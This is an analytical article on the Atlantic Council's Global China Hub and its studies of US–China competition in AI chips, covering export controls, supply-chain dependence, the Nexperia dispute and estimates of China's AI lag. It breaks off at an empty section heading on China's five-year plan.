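# The Atlantic Council's Global China Hub on US–China competition in AI and semiconductors

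## The Hub and the chip controls it writes about

The Global China Hub is the China programme of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that works on foreign policy and US alliances. Since 2023 it has published studies, workshop summaries and commentary on US–China competition in artificial intelligence and semiconductors, the chips that AI runs on. Much of this work is about export controls, which are government rules that ban firms from selling certain goods, software or services abroad, or require them to get a licence first.

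### The Hub's place in the Atlantic Council

The Council founded the Hub in September 2021. *Global China Hub* (2022), the Council's annual report on the new programme, said the Hub was needed because no single centre could handle China's rise alone. The Hub would bring together the China work of the Council's fourteen other programmes and add some of its own. It had three subjects: China's influence on other countries, global institutions and democratic values; political and economic change under Xi Jinping; and China's "drive to dominate emerging technologies" and what that meant for individual rights and privacy.

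The Hub still printed those aims in its publications in March 2023. The Atlantic Council now describes it more loosely, as a programme that "tracks Beijing's actions and their global impacts" and makes recommendations to policymakers "in Washington and beyond". Technology is no longer in the short description but is still part of the Hub's work. In 2025, the Hub took a delegation to Beijing to assess China's newest technology, according to the Atlantic Council's latest annual report.

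Both of the Hub's directors have worked for the US government. David Shullman, the founding director, had been a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency. After leaving the Hub, he became national intelligence officer for China, and a profile by the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, lists him in that post. Melanie Hart took over on 9 September 2024. She came from the State Department, where, according to the Atlantic Council (2024), she had written the department's semiconductor strategy for an international fund under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States. The Atlantic Council's staff profile still lists her as senior director.

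Samantha Wong, whom the Atlantic Council lists as an assistant director, focuses on defence and technology. An undated Atlantic Council profile lists Caroline Costello as a programme assistant, but that title may be out of date, since she, Hart and Wong wrote a piece for the Atlantic Council on China's new five-year plan in March 2026. Hanna Dohmen wrote the memos most relevant here, as part of a series called "China's tech ambitions". They cover how a government should choose which technologies to promote or protect, where China's AI development is heading, and how the two countries compete for influence in the Global South. The series also goes well beyond chips. Ngor Luong, then a fellow at the Hub, wrote on 5G networks, and Dakota Cary, another fellow, wrote with Eugenio Benincasa on Chinese hacking contests.

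The evidence behind the Hub's work on chips and AI varies a good deal. *United States–China Semiconductor Standoff*, a March 2023 supply-chain study by Jeremy Mark and Dexter Tiff Roberts for the Atlantic Council, draws on trade figures, company results, press reports and remarks from a few unnamed insiders. The Council's 2024 "strategic insights memos" mostly summarise private expert workshops, so outsiders can't check them against what the experts said. Hub staff have also published readings of Chinese government plans, which anyone can check against the plans themselves. The rest is commentary written quickly after events such as a decision to allow or block a chip sale.

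The byline and the centre named on a piece are a better guide to who should be credited than the Hub's web page, which also lists work by other Atlantic Council centres. In mid-November 2026 the top of that page had an article on a Ukrainian attack on the Crimean Bridge, from the Council's UkraineAlert series, along with several economics posts from its Econographics series. The Council's separate GeoEconomics Center and technology programmes also publish on chips or AI. The cover of the 2023 study names both the GeoEconomics Center and the Hub, though Mark belonged to the GeoEconomics Center and Roberts to the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security.

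### Funders and partners

The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University paid for at least part of the 2023 study. According to a note at the end, the institute's support "made this issue brief possible", but the institute bears no responsibility for the content. In February 2024 the Hub and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation concerned with technology competition, jointly held a private workshop that led to Dohmen's first memo.

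Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Council takes no positions as an organisation, and its publications represent only their authors' views. Donors must agree that the Council keeps control of the content and conclusions of anything they sponsor. The Council puts that condition in its acceptance letter for any gift of $250 or more.

Several of those donors have a direct interest in chip policy. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at $50,000 to $99,999, and Qualcomm, another US chip designer, at $100,000 to $249,999. Taiwan's representative office in Washington gave between $250,000 and $499,999, and the US Defense and State Departments each gave $1 million or more. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all large buyers of AI chips, are also on the list. These sums went to the Council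 as a whole, and the list does not show how much reached the Hub.

In January 2023 Responsible Statecraft (2023), the Quincy Institute's online magazine, accused the Atlantic Council of not disclosing conflicts of interest. The Council replied that it names its donors on its website and in its annual report, and cited its four-star rating from Charity Navigator, which grades non-profits. The magazine answered that an organisation can earn four stars without naming any donors.

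Among the donors, Nvidia loses sales when chip controls tighten, while the Defense Department has reasons to want them tight, so the money does not point to a bias in one direction. The independence policy covers the content of commissioned papers but has less bearing on which papers find a sponsor, and raising money from companies, governments and foundations is part of the Hub director's job, according to an Atlantic Council job notice. The Hub's purpose probably shapes its output more than any one donor does. It exists to advise the United States and its allies on a challenge from China, and its work is best read as advice to one side. Hart's career is both an advantage and a possible source of bias, because she knows US semiconductor policy from the inside and helped to make some of it.

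### What the chips do and who makes them

Training a large AI model takes a huge number of fairly simple calculations, many of which can run at the same time. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors built for this parallel work. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, so the total computing power depends on how powerful each chip is, how many chips a developer can get, and how fast the chips exchange data.

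Memory sets a further limit, as explained in *Where the Chips Fall* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks layers of memory chips and connects them to the processor over very short distances, raised the flow from about 25 gigabytes a second to 3.35 terabytes a second, more than a hundredfold. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supplied essentially all of this memory in 2023.

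No country makes advanced chips alone. By an estimate that Mark and Roberts quote, a single chip can go through more than a thousand production steps and cross international borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. They and CSIS describe roughly this division of labour:

| Stage | Main countries and firms |
|---|---|
| Design software | United States (Synopsys, Cadence); Siemens EDA, a German-US firm |
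| Design of the most advanced chips | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom); Taiwan |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC); South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) |
| Chipmaking equipment | United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA); Netherlands (ASML); Japan (Tokyo Electron) |
| Assembly, packaging and testing, in which workers and machines cut, enclose and check the finished silicon | China, Taiwan, Southeast Asia |

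Some of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers control them that those suppliers, or their governments, can cut others off. The clearest case is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Only ASML makes the machines, which cost about $200 million each. China is a large buyer of chips and a growing producer, but the United States and a few of its allies control most of the chokepoints for advanced chips.

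### Sullivan's change of goal

For years the US government allowed most of this trade. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). From 2018 the first Trump administration tightened controls, mostly firm by firm. It used the entity list, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send US-controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the list. The administration also persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

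Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a broader aim on 16 September 2022 at a summit run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which later worked with the Hub. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". It now had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and in memory chips, he said.

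If the United States wants a lead of two generations, American firms can sell China older chips as soon as newer ones exist, and Chinese progress does little harm as long as the United States moves at the same pace. But when the aim is the largest possible lead, any Chinese advance counts as a loss, and slowing China becomes a goal in itself. Sullivan said as much when he argued that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and even "degrade their battlefield capabilities". US officials were also thinking of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which turns civilian economic and technological advances into military strength. Under that policy, there is little assurance that a sale to a civilian Chinese firm will not benefit the army.

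### The rule of 7 October 2022

Three weeks after the speech BIS issued the rule from which most later controls descend. It worked at four points in the chain.

BIS began by restricting sales to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for total processing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's best AI chips of the time, the A100 and H100, exceeded both. Because the rule covered only chips over both thresholds, Nvidia could comply by slowing the connection and leaving most of the computing power intact. It soon sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600.

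The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, because blocking finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make their own. For logic chips, it covered equipment for the generation that the industry calls 14 or 16 nanometres and for newer generations, which have smaller numbers. BIS left equipment for older generations largely unrestricted. CSIS adds that the controls also covered design software and the components that China would need to build such equipment itself.

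Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over a foreign-made item if its maker used US technology, software or equipment. BIS applied this rule to Huawei in 2020, and in October 2022 extended it to advanced chips that factories in third countries make for Chinese customers. A factory in Taiwan that uses American tools therefore needs US permission to fill certain Chinese orders.

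In the last part, which surprised the industry most, BIS barred "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, from supporting advanced chip production in China. Mark and Roberts report that hundreds of engineers from American companies, including Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, suddenly left their posts at China's leading chipmakers. ASML told its American staff to stop servicing Chinese customers. The ban also undercut a long Chinese campaign to recruit foreign engineers, many of them Taiwanese or Chinese holders of US green cards.

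The Biden administration insisted that it wanted only to restrict cutting-edge chips with military uses, not to cripple China's chip industry. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the consultancy SemiAnalysis, called the rule "a declaration of full-scale technological economic cold war". He described the result as forced decoupling, the separation of two countries' trade, investment and research in a sector.

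BIS tightened the controls three times before Biden left office, largely to close gaps that companies had found. In October 2023 it dropped the test of connection speed, lowered the processing-power threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also extended restrictions to 43 more countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, on which Huawei's AI chips depended, and added 140 Chinese organisations to the entity list. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, because companies could until then legally ship machines built overseas to advanced Chinese plants if no US person took part. The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 15 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an attempt to stop China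 from obtaining computing power through third countries. The rule exempted 18 close partners from licensing, limited how much computing power each company could send to most other countries, and kept a presumption of refusal for China, Russia and North Korea. It also extended the controls for the first time to the trained parameters of advanced AI models.

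## The 2023 study of the chip supply chain

Jeremy Mark and Dexter Tiff Roberts published their Atlantic Council study five months after the October 2022 export-control rule. Companies had started to estimate their possible losses in China, but few results were available. The study uses trade figures, company results and press reports, which are good evidence of who depended on whom in 2022. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm the controls would do, and for that Mark and Roberts relied on someone else's forecast rather than building a model.

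Mark and Roberts back the core of US policy. Chips that Chinese companies designed and Taiwanese factories made have ended up in China's most advanced weapons, so they call restrictions on the most advanced chips "fully justified". They worry about broader bans. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, and a company that loses its Chinese customers has less to spend on its next product. If foreign rivals take the orders, China still gets the goods. Allies resent rules that Washington writes alone and applies to their companies. In time, Mark and Roberts warn, foreign firms may make chips and machines without any American technology, and US law would no longer apply to those sales.

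They also see a political value in trade with China, because interdependence "can serve as a brake on Beijing's worst political impulses". This part of the argument has the least evidence. Their main example is Taiwan, which sold about 60% of its chip output to China. Taiwan's leaders kept stressing those ties, yet Chinese military pressure still grew. Their section on South Korea includes a clear counterexample, since China punished the country economically in 2016 for hosting a US antimissile system, despite deep trade between the two. Trade may have kept matters from getting worse, but the study doesn't provide the evidence needed to determine whether it did.

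### Who depended on China

China imported more than $430 billion of chips in 2021, and Mark and Roberts expected the controls to affect only a small part of that, mainly AI chips. They saw more danger for the companies that sell machines to Chinese factories and for the Korean memory makers that had built factories in China.

| Company | Link to China in the 2023 study |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials (US, equipment) | 33% of equipment sales before the October 2022 rule |
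| Lam Research (US, equipment) | 31% of equipment sales before the rule |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan, equipment) | About a quarter of revenue |
| ASML (Netherlands, equipment) | About 15% of revenue in 2021 |
| SK Hynix (South Korea, memory) | Half of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, comes from Wuxi |
| Samsung (South Korea, memory) | 40% of its NAND, the memory used for storage, comes from Xian |
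| TSMC (Taiwan, contract manufacturing) | About 10% of sales, half the share before US sanctions on Huawei |

The rest of the world depends on TSMC, which makes 92% of the most advanced chips, according to the study. Its two factories in China make older generations of chips, so the controls barely affected them. Korean-owned plants in China were more exposed because they relied on American equipment, which they could keep using only under one-year waivers from the US government. Soon after the rule, SK Hynix said it might consider selling its Chinese operations. China also stood to lose, since Samsung and SK Hynix met about 45% of its demand for memory chips.

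Several American chip companies looked even more dependent, with Qualcomm, Qorvo, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each drawing about half their revenue from mainland China. These figures can be misleading, though, because many of the chips go into phones and computers that Chinese factories assemble for foreign brands. China accounts for 60% of world chip demand if those chips are included, but about 23% if the count covers only chips that Chinese companies buy for their own devices.

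### The $83 billion worst case

Mark and Roberts write that if US chip sales to China fell to zero, American companies would lose $83 billion a year, 124,000 jobs would disappear and research spending would drop by $12 billion. They attribute the estimate to the "American Chamber of Commerce", but the fact sheet in their footnote is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*. The Chamber took the numbers from the Boston Consulting Group's *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), which was commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* cites the same model, so warnings that look independent rest on a single study.

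The model starts with US chip companies' 2018 revenue of $226 billion and assumes a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers. China retaliates by banning American software and devices. US companies lose $62 billion almost immediately as Chinese buyers switch to other suppliers. The lower revenue forces them to cut research, which makes their products less competitive everywhere, and they lose another $25 billion. Shifts in the device market add back $4 billion, so the net loss is $83 billion, or 37% of revenue.

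Research spending would fall by about 14 cents for every dollar of lost sales ($12 billion divided by $83 billion). This ratio rests on an assumption that companies would keep spending roughly the same share of revenue on research, not on observations of their behavior. If they chose to protect shareholders' returns instead, Varas and Varadarajan think the cut could reach 60%, which the Chamber puts at $24 billion, or 29 cents per dollar. Of the 124,000 lost jobs, 37,000 would be in the chip industry itself.

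The October 2022 rule undermined one of the model's main assumptions. Varas and Varadarajan assumed that Asian and European suppliers would keep unrestricted access to American design software and equipment, and could therefore take over the Chinese orders. The foreign direct product rule now prevents them from doing so for advanced chips. American companies still lose the sales, but their rivals gain much less, so American competitiveness should decline less than the model predicts.

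The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has since modelled the same worst case with newer data. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) puts the first-year loss at $77 billion, the fall in research at $14 billion and the loss of industry jobs at more than 80,000. The direct loss is 24% of the industry's 2024 revenue, close to the older estimate of 27% of 2018 revenue. Long's estimate of industry job losses is more than twice the older one, although her total revenue loss is smaller, so both job estimates are best treated as rough. She assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule.

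### What American companies actually lost

Varas and Varadarajan also modelled a milder case, in which Washington merely kept the entity-list restrictions of early 2020. They expected the US share of the world chip market to fall from 48% to 40% within three to five years, and revenue to fall by 16%. Washington went well beyond those restrictions, yet in 2024, by Long's figures, American companies had 50.4% of the market and $318 billion in revenue, about 40% more than in 2018. They spent $56 billion on research, up from $39 billion, and still supplied half of China's demand.

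The AI boom raised demand for American chips, and sales might have been higher still without the controls. But the downward spiral that the industry's consultants forecast, and that Mark and Roberts feared, had not begun by 2024.

Equipment makers fared better at first than the study suggested. Applied Materials made a third of its equipment sales in China before the rule. China accounted for 45% of its total revenue by early 2024 and 31%, or $2.2 billion in a quarter, a year later, according to Fortune (2025). Equipment sales and total revenue are slightly different measures, but the rise is too large to be explained by that difference. Chinese factories could still buy equipment for older generations of chips, which the rule left largely unrestricted. Equipment makers' total revenue kept growing even when Chinese orders fell in 2025, because AI had set off a building boom elsewhere.

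Revenue figures do not capture all the harm to companies. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research that found American companies affected by the controls had become wary of dealing even with Chinese firms outside the controls. They were also not forming new relationships with firms in allied countries to replace that business. This supports a narrower version of the study's concern: that uncertainty about future rules discourages business that the current rules allow.

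### The four recommendations and Chip 4

Mark and Roberts expected more controls to come, including limits on American investment in Chinese chip companies. They were right: besides the later BIS rules, Biden ordered investment curbs in August 2023. With that prospect in mind, they made four recommendations:

- **Supply chains.** Washington should consult chip companies and allies before it adds restrictions, so that it does not damage important suppliers by accident.
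- **Interdependence.** It should choose narrow restrictions over blanket bans on trade and investment.
- **Diplomacy.** It should negotiate controls with allies, and stop announcing them first and seeking support afterwards.
- **Weak points at home.** It should pay for chip packaging capacity in the western hemisphere, with Mexico as the likeliest site, and train more engineers. By one estimate the CHIPS Act investments would require 50,000 of them in five years. Visa rules should let foreign students, Chinese students included, study and work in the United States, with precautions against espionage.

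For diplomacy, Mark and Roberts favored working through Chip 4, a proposed group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. News of the American plan emerged in March 2022, according to the Swedish institute ISDP (2023). Taiwan welcomed it, partly for the recognition it would bring. South Korea, which had much more production in China to protect, attended the first meeting but avoided committing itself. No second meeting had taken place by January 2023. Mark and Roberts wanted to give Taiwan equal status and to bring in Europe, above all the Netherlands, because the group could not control the most important machines without ASML's home government.

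One encouraging precedent came in January 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan agreed, after four months of talks, to restrict sales of advanced equipment to China. The deal reportedly covered some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are slightly less advanced than its extreme ultraviolet ones. The governments did not publish the terms, and Mark and Roberts doubted that the deal had settled the underlying commercial conflict. Their doubt looks reasonable, because CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found gaps in compliance between American and allied companies, and BIS resorted to US law again with its December 2024 rule on equipment built abroad.

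### Nexperia and the packaging chokepoint

The study's most useful warning was that chokepoints "can work both ways". Most writing on chips in early 2023 dealt with what the United States could withhold from China, but factories in the United States often send finished silicon to China for assembly, packaging and testing. The United States still has less than 3% of world capacity for this work, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025).

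The test came in the autumn of 2025 with Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group that the United States put on the entity list in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries more than half owned by a listed company, including Nexperia, as S&P Global (2025) reported.

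The next day the Dutch economy minister took control of major decisions at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he acted because the chief executive had improperly moved money, technology and other assets to a foreign company. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under a trustee. The minister denied acting under American pressure, but the court later found signs that the chief executive had changed the company's strategy because he expected US sanctions. The American listing therefore probably helped set off the dispute.

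China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia makes most of its silicon in Germany and Britain, but more than 70% of its chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, according to an article in Lawfare, a US legal and security publication. The parts cost a fraction of a penny each. The Jerusalem Post reported that without them, Nissan and Honda cut production and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours. SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025) explains that manufacturers could not quickly switch suppliers because approving a substitute part normally takes months.

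Nexperia's Dutch management also controlled a chokepoint, the supply of silicon wafers (the discs that hold the unfinished chips) to the company's Chinese plant. It stopped sending them on 26 October. According to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, it said the plant had broken agreed payment terms.

A trade deal between Washington and Beijing ended the worst of the dispute. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China lifted its export ban on 9 November, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The Dutch minister suspended his order ten days later. But Nexperia was still split in September 2026. Its Dutch head office had no access to the packaging plants in China, and the Chinese business could not get wafers from Europe, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Wingtech is suing Nexperia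 and others for 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, as reported in China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China, Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

The warning about packaging therefore held up well, although Mark and Roberts were thinking of American chipmakers and the damage fell mainly on European and Japanese carmakers. The case also supports their call for diplomacy. An American rule affected a company based in an allied country, the Dutch government had to ask for an exemption, and supplies resumed through a deal to which the Netherlands was not a party. Some Dutch members of parliament asked why their own government had not consulted its European partners.

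The Nexperia dispute is harder to reconcile with the idea that trade discourages conflict, because Beijing used the dependence that was supposed to restrain it. Mutual dependence may also have helped end the export ban within weeks, since Nexperia's Chinese plants needed European silicon and Chinese exporters needed customers, but it did not prevent the confrontation.

This strengthens the case for the proposed packaging plants in Mexico, but they would help in a crisis only if they were large enough and customers had approved their parts in advance. Nexperia already had packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, and they could not cover the shortage.

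### How far to restrict equipment

The study's case for restraint is weakest on chipmaking equipment. Unlike a shipment of chips, a machine can keep producing chips for years. Nvidia got around the first chip limits with a redesign, but Chinese factories can't get around the loss of machines so easily. Mark and Roberts themselves say that the equipment controls target "a critical vulnerability". Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Understanding U.S.-China Decoupling*, which argues for keeping access to the Chinese market, approved of the pressure on the Dutch to withhold an advanced machine. Withholding it would keep China reliant on foreign factories that Washington could control more easily.

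Supporters of tighter rules can also point out that Applied Materials, a leading American supplier, earned a larger share of its revenue in China after the rule than before it. That is odd if the aim is to hold back Chinese production. The companies' results to 2024 also weaken the main objection to tighter rules, which is that the companies could not afford the loss.

Evidence on Chinese output is less clear. In 2018 Chinese chip companies' sales equalled 14% of the country's demand, and the government was aiming for 70% by 2025. The same ratio, calculated from Long's figures for 2024, is about 19%. This is slow progress and falls below the 25% to 40% that analysts had forecast for 2025. But the ratio leaves out contract manufacturers, so it does not measure how many AI chips Chinese factories can make. It also does not separate the effect of equipment controls from the ordinary difficulty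 of catching up.

Nexperia is a more recent example, involving older kinds of chip. After its Chinese business lost its supply of European wafers, it turned to Chinese manufacturers and reached trial production with them in July and August 2026. The head of the business told Yicai Global that its three main product lines would have a wholly Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. He has good reason to exaggerate, and trial production is some way from full supply, but if he is even roughly right, China replaced a European supplier in little more than a year. The cut-off gave the company a motive to switch, as Mark and Roberts would have predicted. Chinese factories already had suitable machines, which advocates of tighter controls object to.

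Extending the controls to equipment for making older generations of chips would slow that kind of substitution. It would also need Dutch and Japanese agreement, since ASML and Tokyo Electron could otherwise take the orders. And it would provoke Beijing over the same cheap chips whose shortage stopped car production in 2025.

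## Workshops and readings of China's plans

In 2024, the Hub turned to private workshops of experts and officials to judge how good China's AI models are and what Beijing will do next. The trade figures and company accounts that Mark and Roberts relied on are little help with those questions. Most of the Hub's strategic insights memos come from these workshops.

The memos report what "participants noted" or "participants highlighted", without names or numbers. A July 2024 workshop on the Global South was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Anonymity lets officials and company staff speak more freely than they would in print, so a memo can give a good idea of the range of informed opinion. But readers can't tell whether a view came from an engineer or a lobbyist, how many people held it, or what data they had. The views in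 a memo also depend on whom the hosts invited and what the author chose to include.

### Choosing technologies to promote or protect

In February 2024 the Hub and the Special Competitive Studies Project tested a method for deciding which technologies a government should promote at home, for example with research grants, and where it should protect a lead by limiting what rivals can buy. *Developing an actionable framework to guide promotion and protection policies* (Dohmen 2024) explains how the method worked.

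The method has 21 questions in three categories. "Technology" questions cover how much a product matters to national security and the economy. "Rival" questions cover China's strength and intentions, and "domestic" questions cover American strengths and weaknesses, the role of allies, and politics. Participants worked in groups, scoring each technology from one to ten in each category and then ranking five of them: commercial drones, electric vehicles, genomic sequencers, the Internet of Things and mobile applications.

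Dohmen publishes no scores, but invented ones can show how the exercise works. Drones are useful in war and in civilian jobs such as inspecting power lines, so a group might give them 6 for technology. Chinese companies, above all DJI, lead the market, which suggests 9 for the rival category. If the domestic score is 6, the average is 7. Suppose the group gives genomic sequencers 8, 6 and 6, an average of 6.7, so drones rank higher. If the group then counts the technology score double, drones fall to 6.75 and sequencers rise to 7, which reverses the order even though the individual scores are unchanged.

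Dohmen raises this problem of weights but doesn't resolve it. She also reports that every group ranked the five technologies in a different order. This is the memo's most reliable finding, because it records what the groups did and doesn't depend on how she summarised their opinions.

She then suggests looking at four risks, which are easier to turn into policy. For drones, they work out roughly like this:

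- **Access.** American users fall behind if they can't get drones as good as their rivals'. Research funding could help.
- **Manufacturing.** A country that can't make enough drones depends on its rival for supplies. This also calls for promotion at home.
- **US adoption.** Chinese drones could collect sensitive data in the United States. Limits on purchases or rules on data would address that.
- **Adoption by other countries.** The same drones could expose the data of US partners, so Washington would need to offer them an alternative.

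Export controls barely feature, because China already makes the drones, but the United States and its allies can withhold AI chips, which China struggles to make. Neither the scores nor the four risks, as Dohmen describes them, account for whether a restriction would work or what it would cost, the questions at issue in the argument over chipmaking equipment.

### What the experts thought in September 2024

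A workshop in July 2024 covered China's progress in AI. Dohmen (2024), in *Assessing China’s AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities*, reports that estimates of China's lag behind the United States ranged from six to 24 months. Both of her examples are public remarks by Chinese executives, so the range reflects what prominent people were saying that summer rather than a measurement. Kai-Fu Lee put his company, 01.AI, six to nine months behind the American leaders, and Joe Tsai of Alibaba said Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind".

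Participants thought China had too many developers for its resources. By August 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had approved more than 180 large language models for general use, leaving many companies to compete for the same investors and chips. Venture capital was shrinking, and participants expected mergers. They thought China might pool resources to push a few laboratories forward.

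They also thought that US export controls made models more expensive to train and run, and could "particularly hinder" large-scale use. Huawei's Ascend 910B, the closest Chinese rival to Nvidia's A100, reportedly lagged behind it in training, and China could produce only limited numbers of such chips.

Participants agreed less about censorship. They leaned towards the view that strict rules on what a model may say could make Chinese models worse, though developers could instead learn from the rules how to control a model's behaviour and so make it safer. Participants were more confident that Beijing cared less about chatbots than about industry, where AI and robots could offset a shrinking workforce. Chinese firms had installed nearly 300,000 industrial robots, compared with about 50,000 in Japan and 40,000 in the United States.

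### DeepSeek and the forecasts

Within four months, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek provided the first test of these judgements. V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. GPT-4o had come out seven months earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. The low end of the workshop's range was about right for V3 and too pessimistic for R1.

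The worry about thin resources looks half right. One of the many developers did break through, and because a hedge fund backed it, the slump in venture capital mattered less. By 2026 money was also easier to find. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments published at Stanford, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society lists several Chinese chip and AI companies that had recently sold shares to the public. But computing power remained scarce. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that small, scattered data centres were competing for a limited pool of AI chips.

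That shortage supports the view that controls make large-scale use harder, but it did not stop Chinese models from spreading. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them, and foreign users can run them on their own chips. The workshop summary does not mention this way around the shortage.

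Censorship clearly did not prevent Chinese companies from building competitive models, but there is less sign that it helped them learn to make models safe. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. One experiment can't settle the matter, but skill at suppressing political topics evidently doesn't automatically carry over to preventing other dangers.

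### The gap in December 2026

The best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months behind the best closed American ones by one measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days that open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months, but only for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those whose questions are private.

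| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on benchmark scores | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, on a general index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

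The table should not be read as a trend, because the two most recent estimates concern different models and different skills. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after Epoch AI published its cybersecurity result, and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The gap between public and private benchmarks also suggests that public scores may overstate a model's ability, since developers can tune it to questions they have seen.

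The gap also depends on when it is measured. If a closed model reaches a score in January and an open model matches it in April, the lag is three months. If closed developers then release a better model in May and open developers release nothing until August, the gap widens even though the open models are no worse than before. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Raschka's figure came six weeks later, after further American releases.

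These estimates are also indirect, because they compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. Some open-weight models are American, such as Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind. The 2024 range mixed one company's view of itself with a judgement about a whole industry. It is reasonable to conclude that China's best models are now closer to the front than the middle of that range implied, but not that the gap has shrunk from, say, 15 months to three. The amount of progress in a month also varies. Epoch AI found that the four-month gap of early 2026 was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

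### Distillation

Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of finding good answers independently. It also weakens chip controls, because the developer can get the answers over the internet without importing chips.

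OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. The *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accepts the charge and describes fraudulent accounts and proxy services that hide users' identities. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, although those companies have an equally obvious reason to deny the charge.

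Moonshot says the gains in its earlier K3 model came from original work on architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that Chinese progress would stop without American models, but weaker evidence that distillation played no part. Moonshot could have kept using answers collected earlier, and a better architecture and better training material can both help the same model, so distillation's share of the progress is still unknown.

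### Reading the five-year plan

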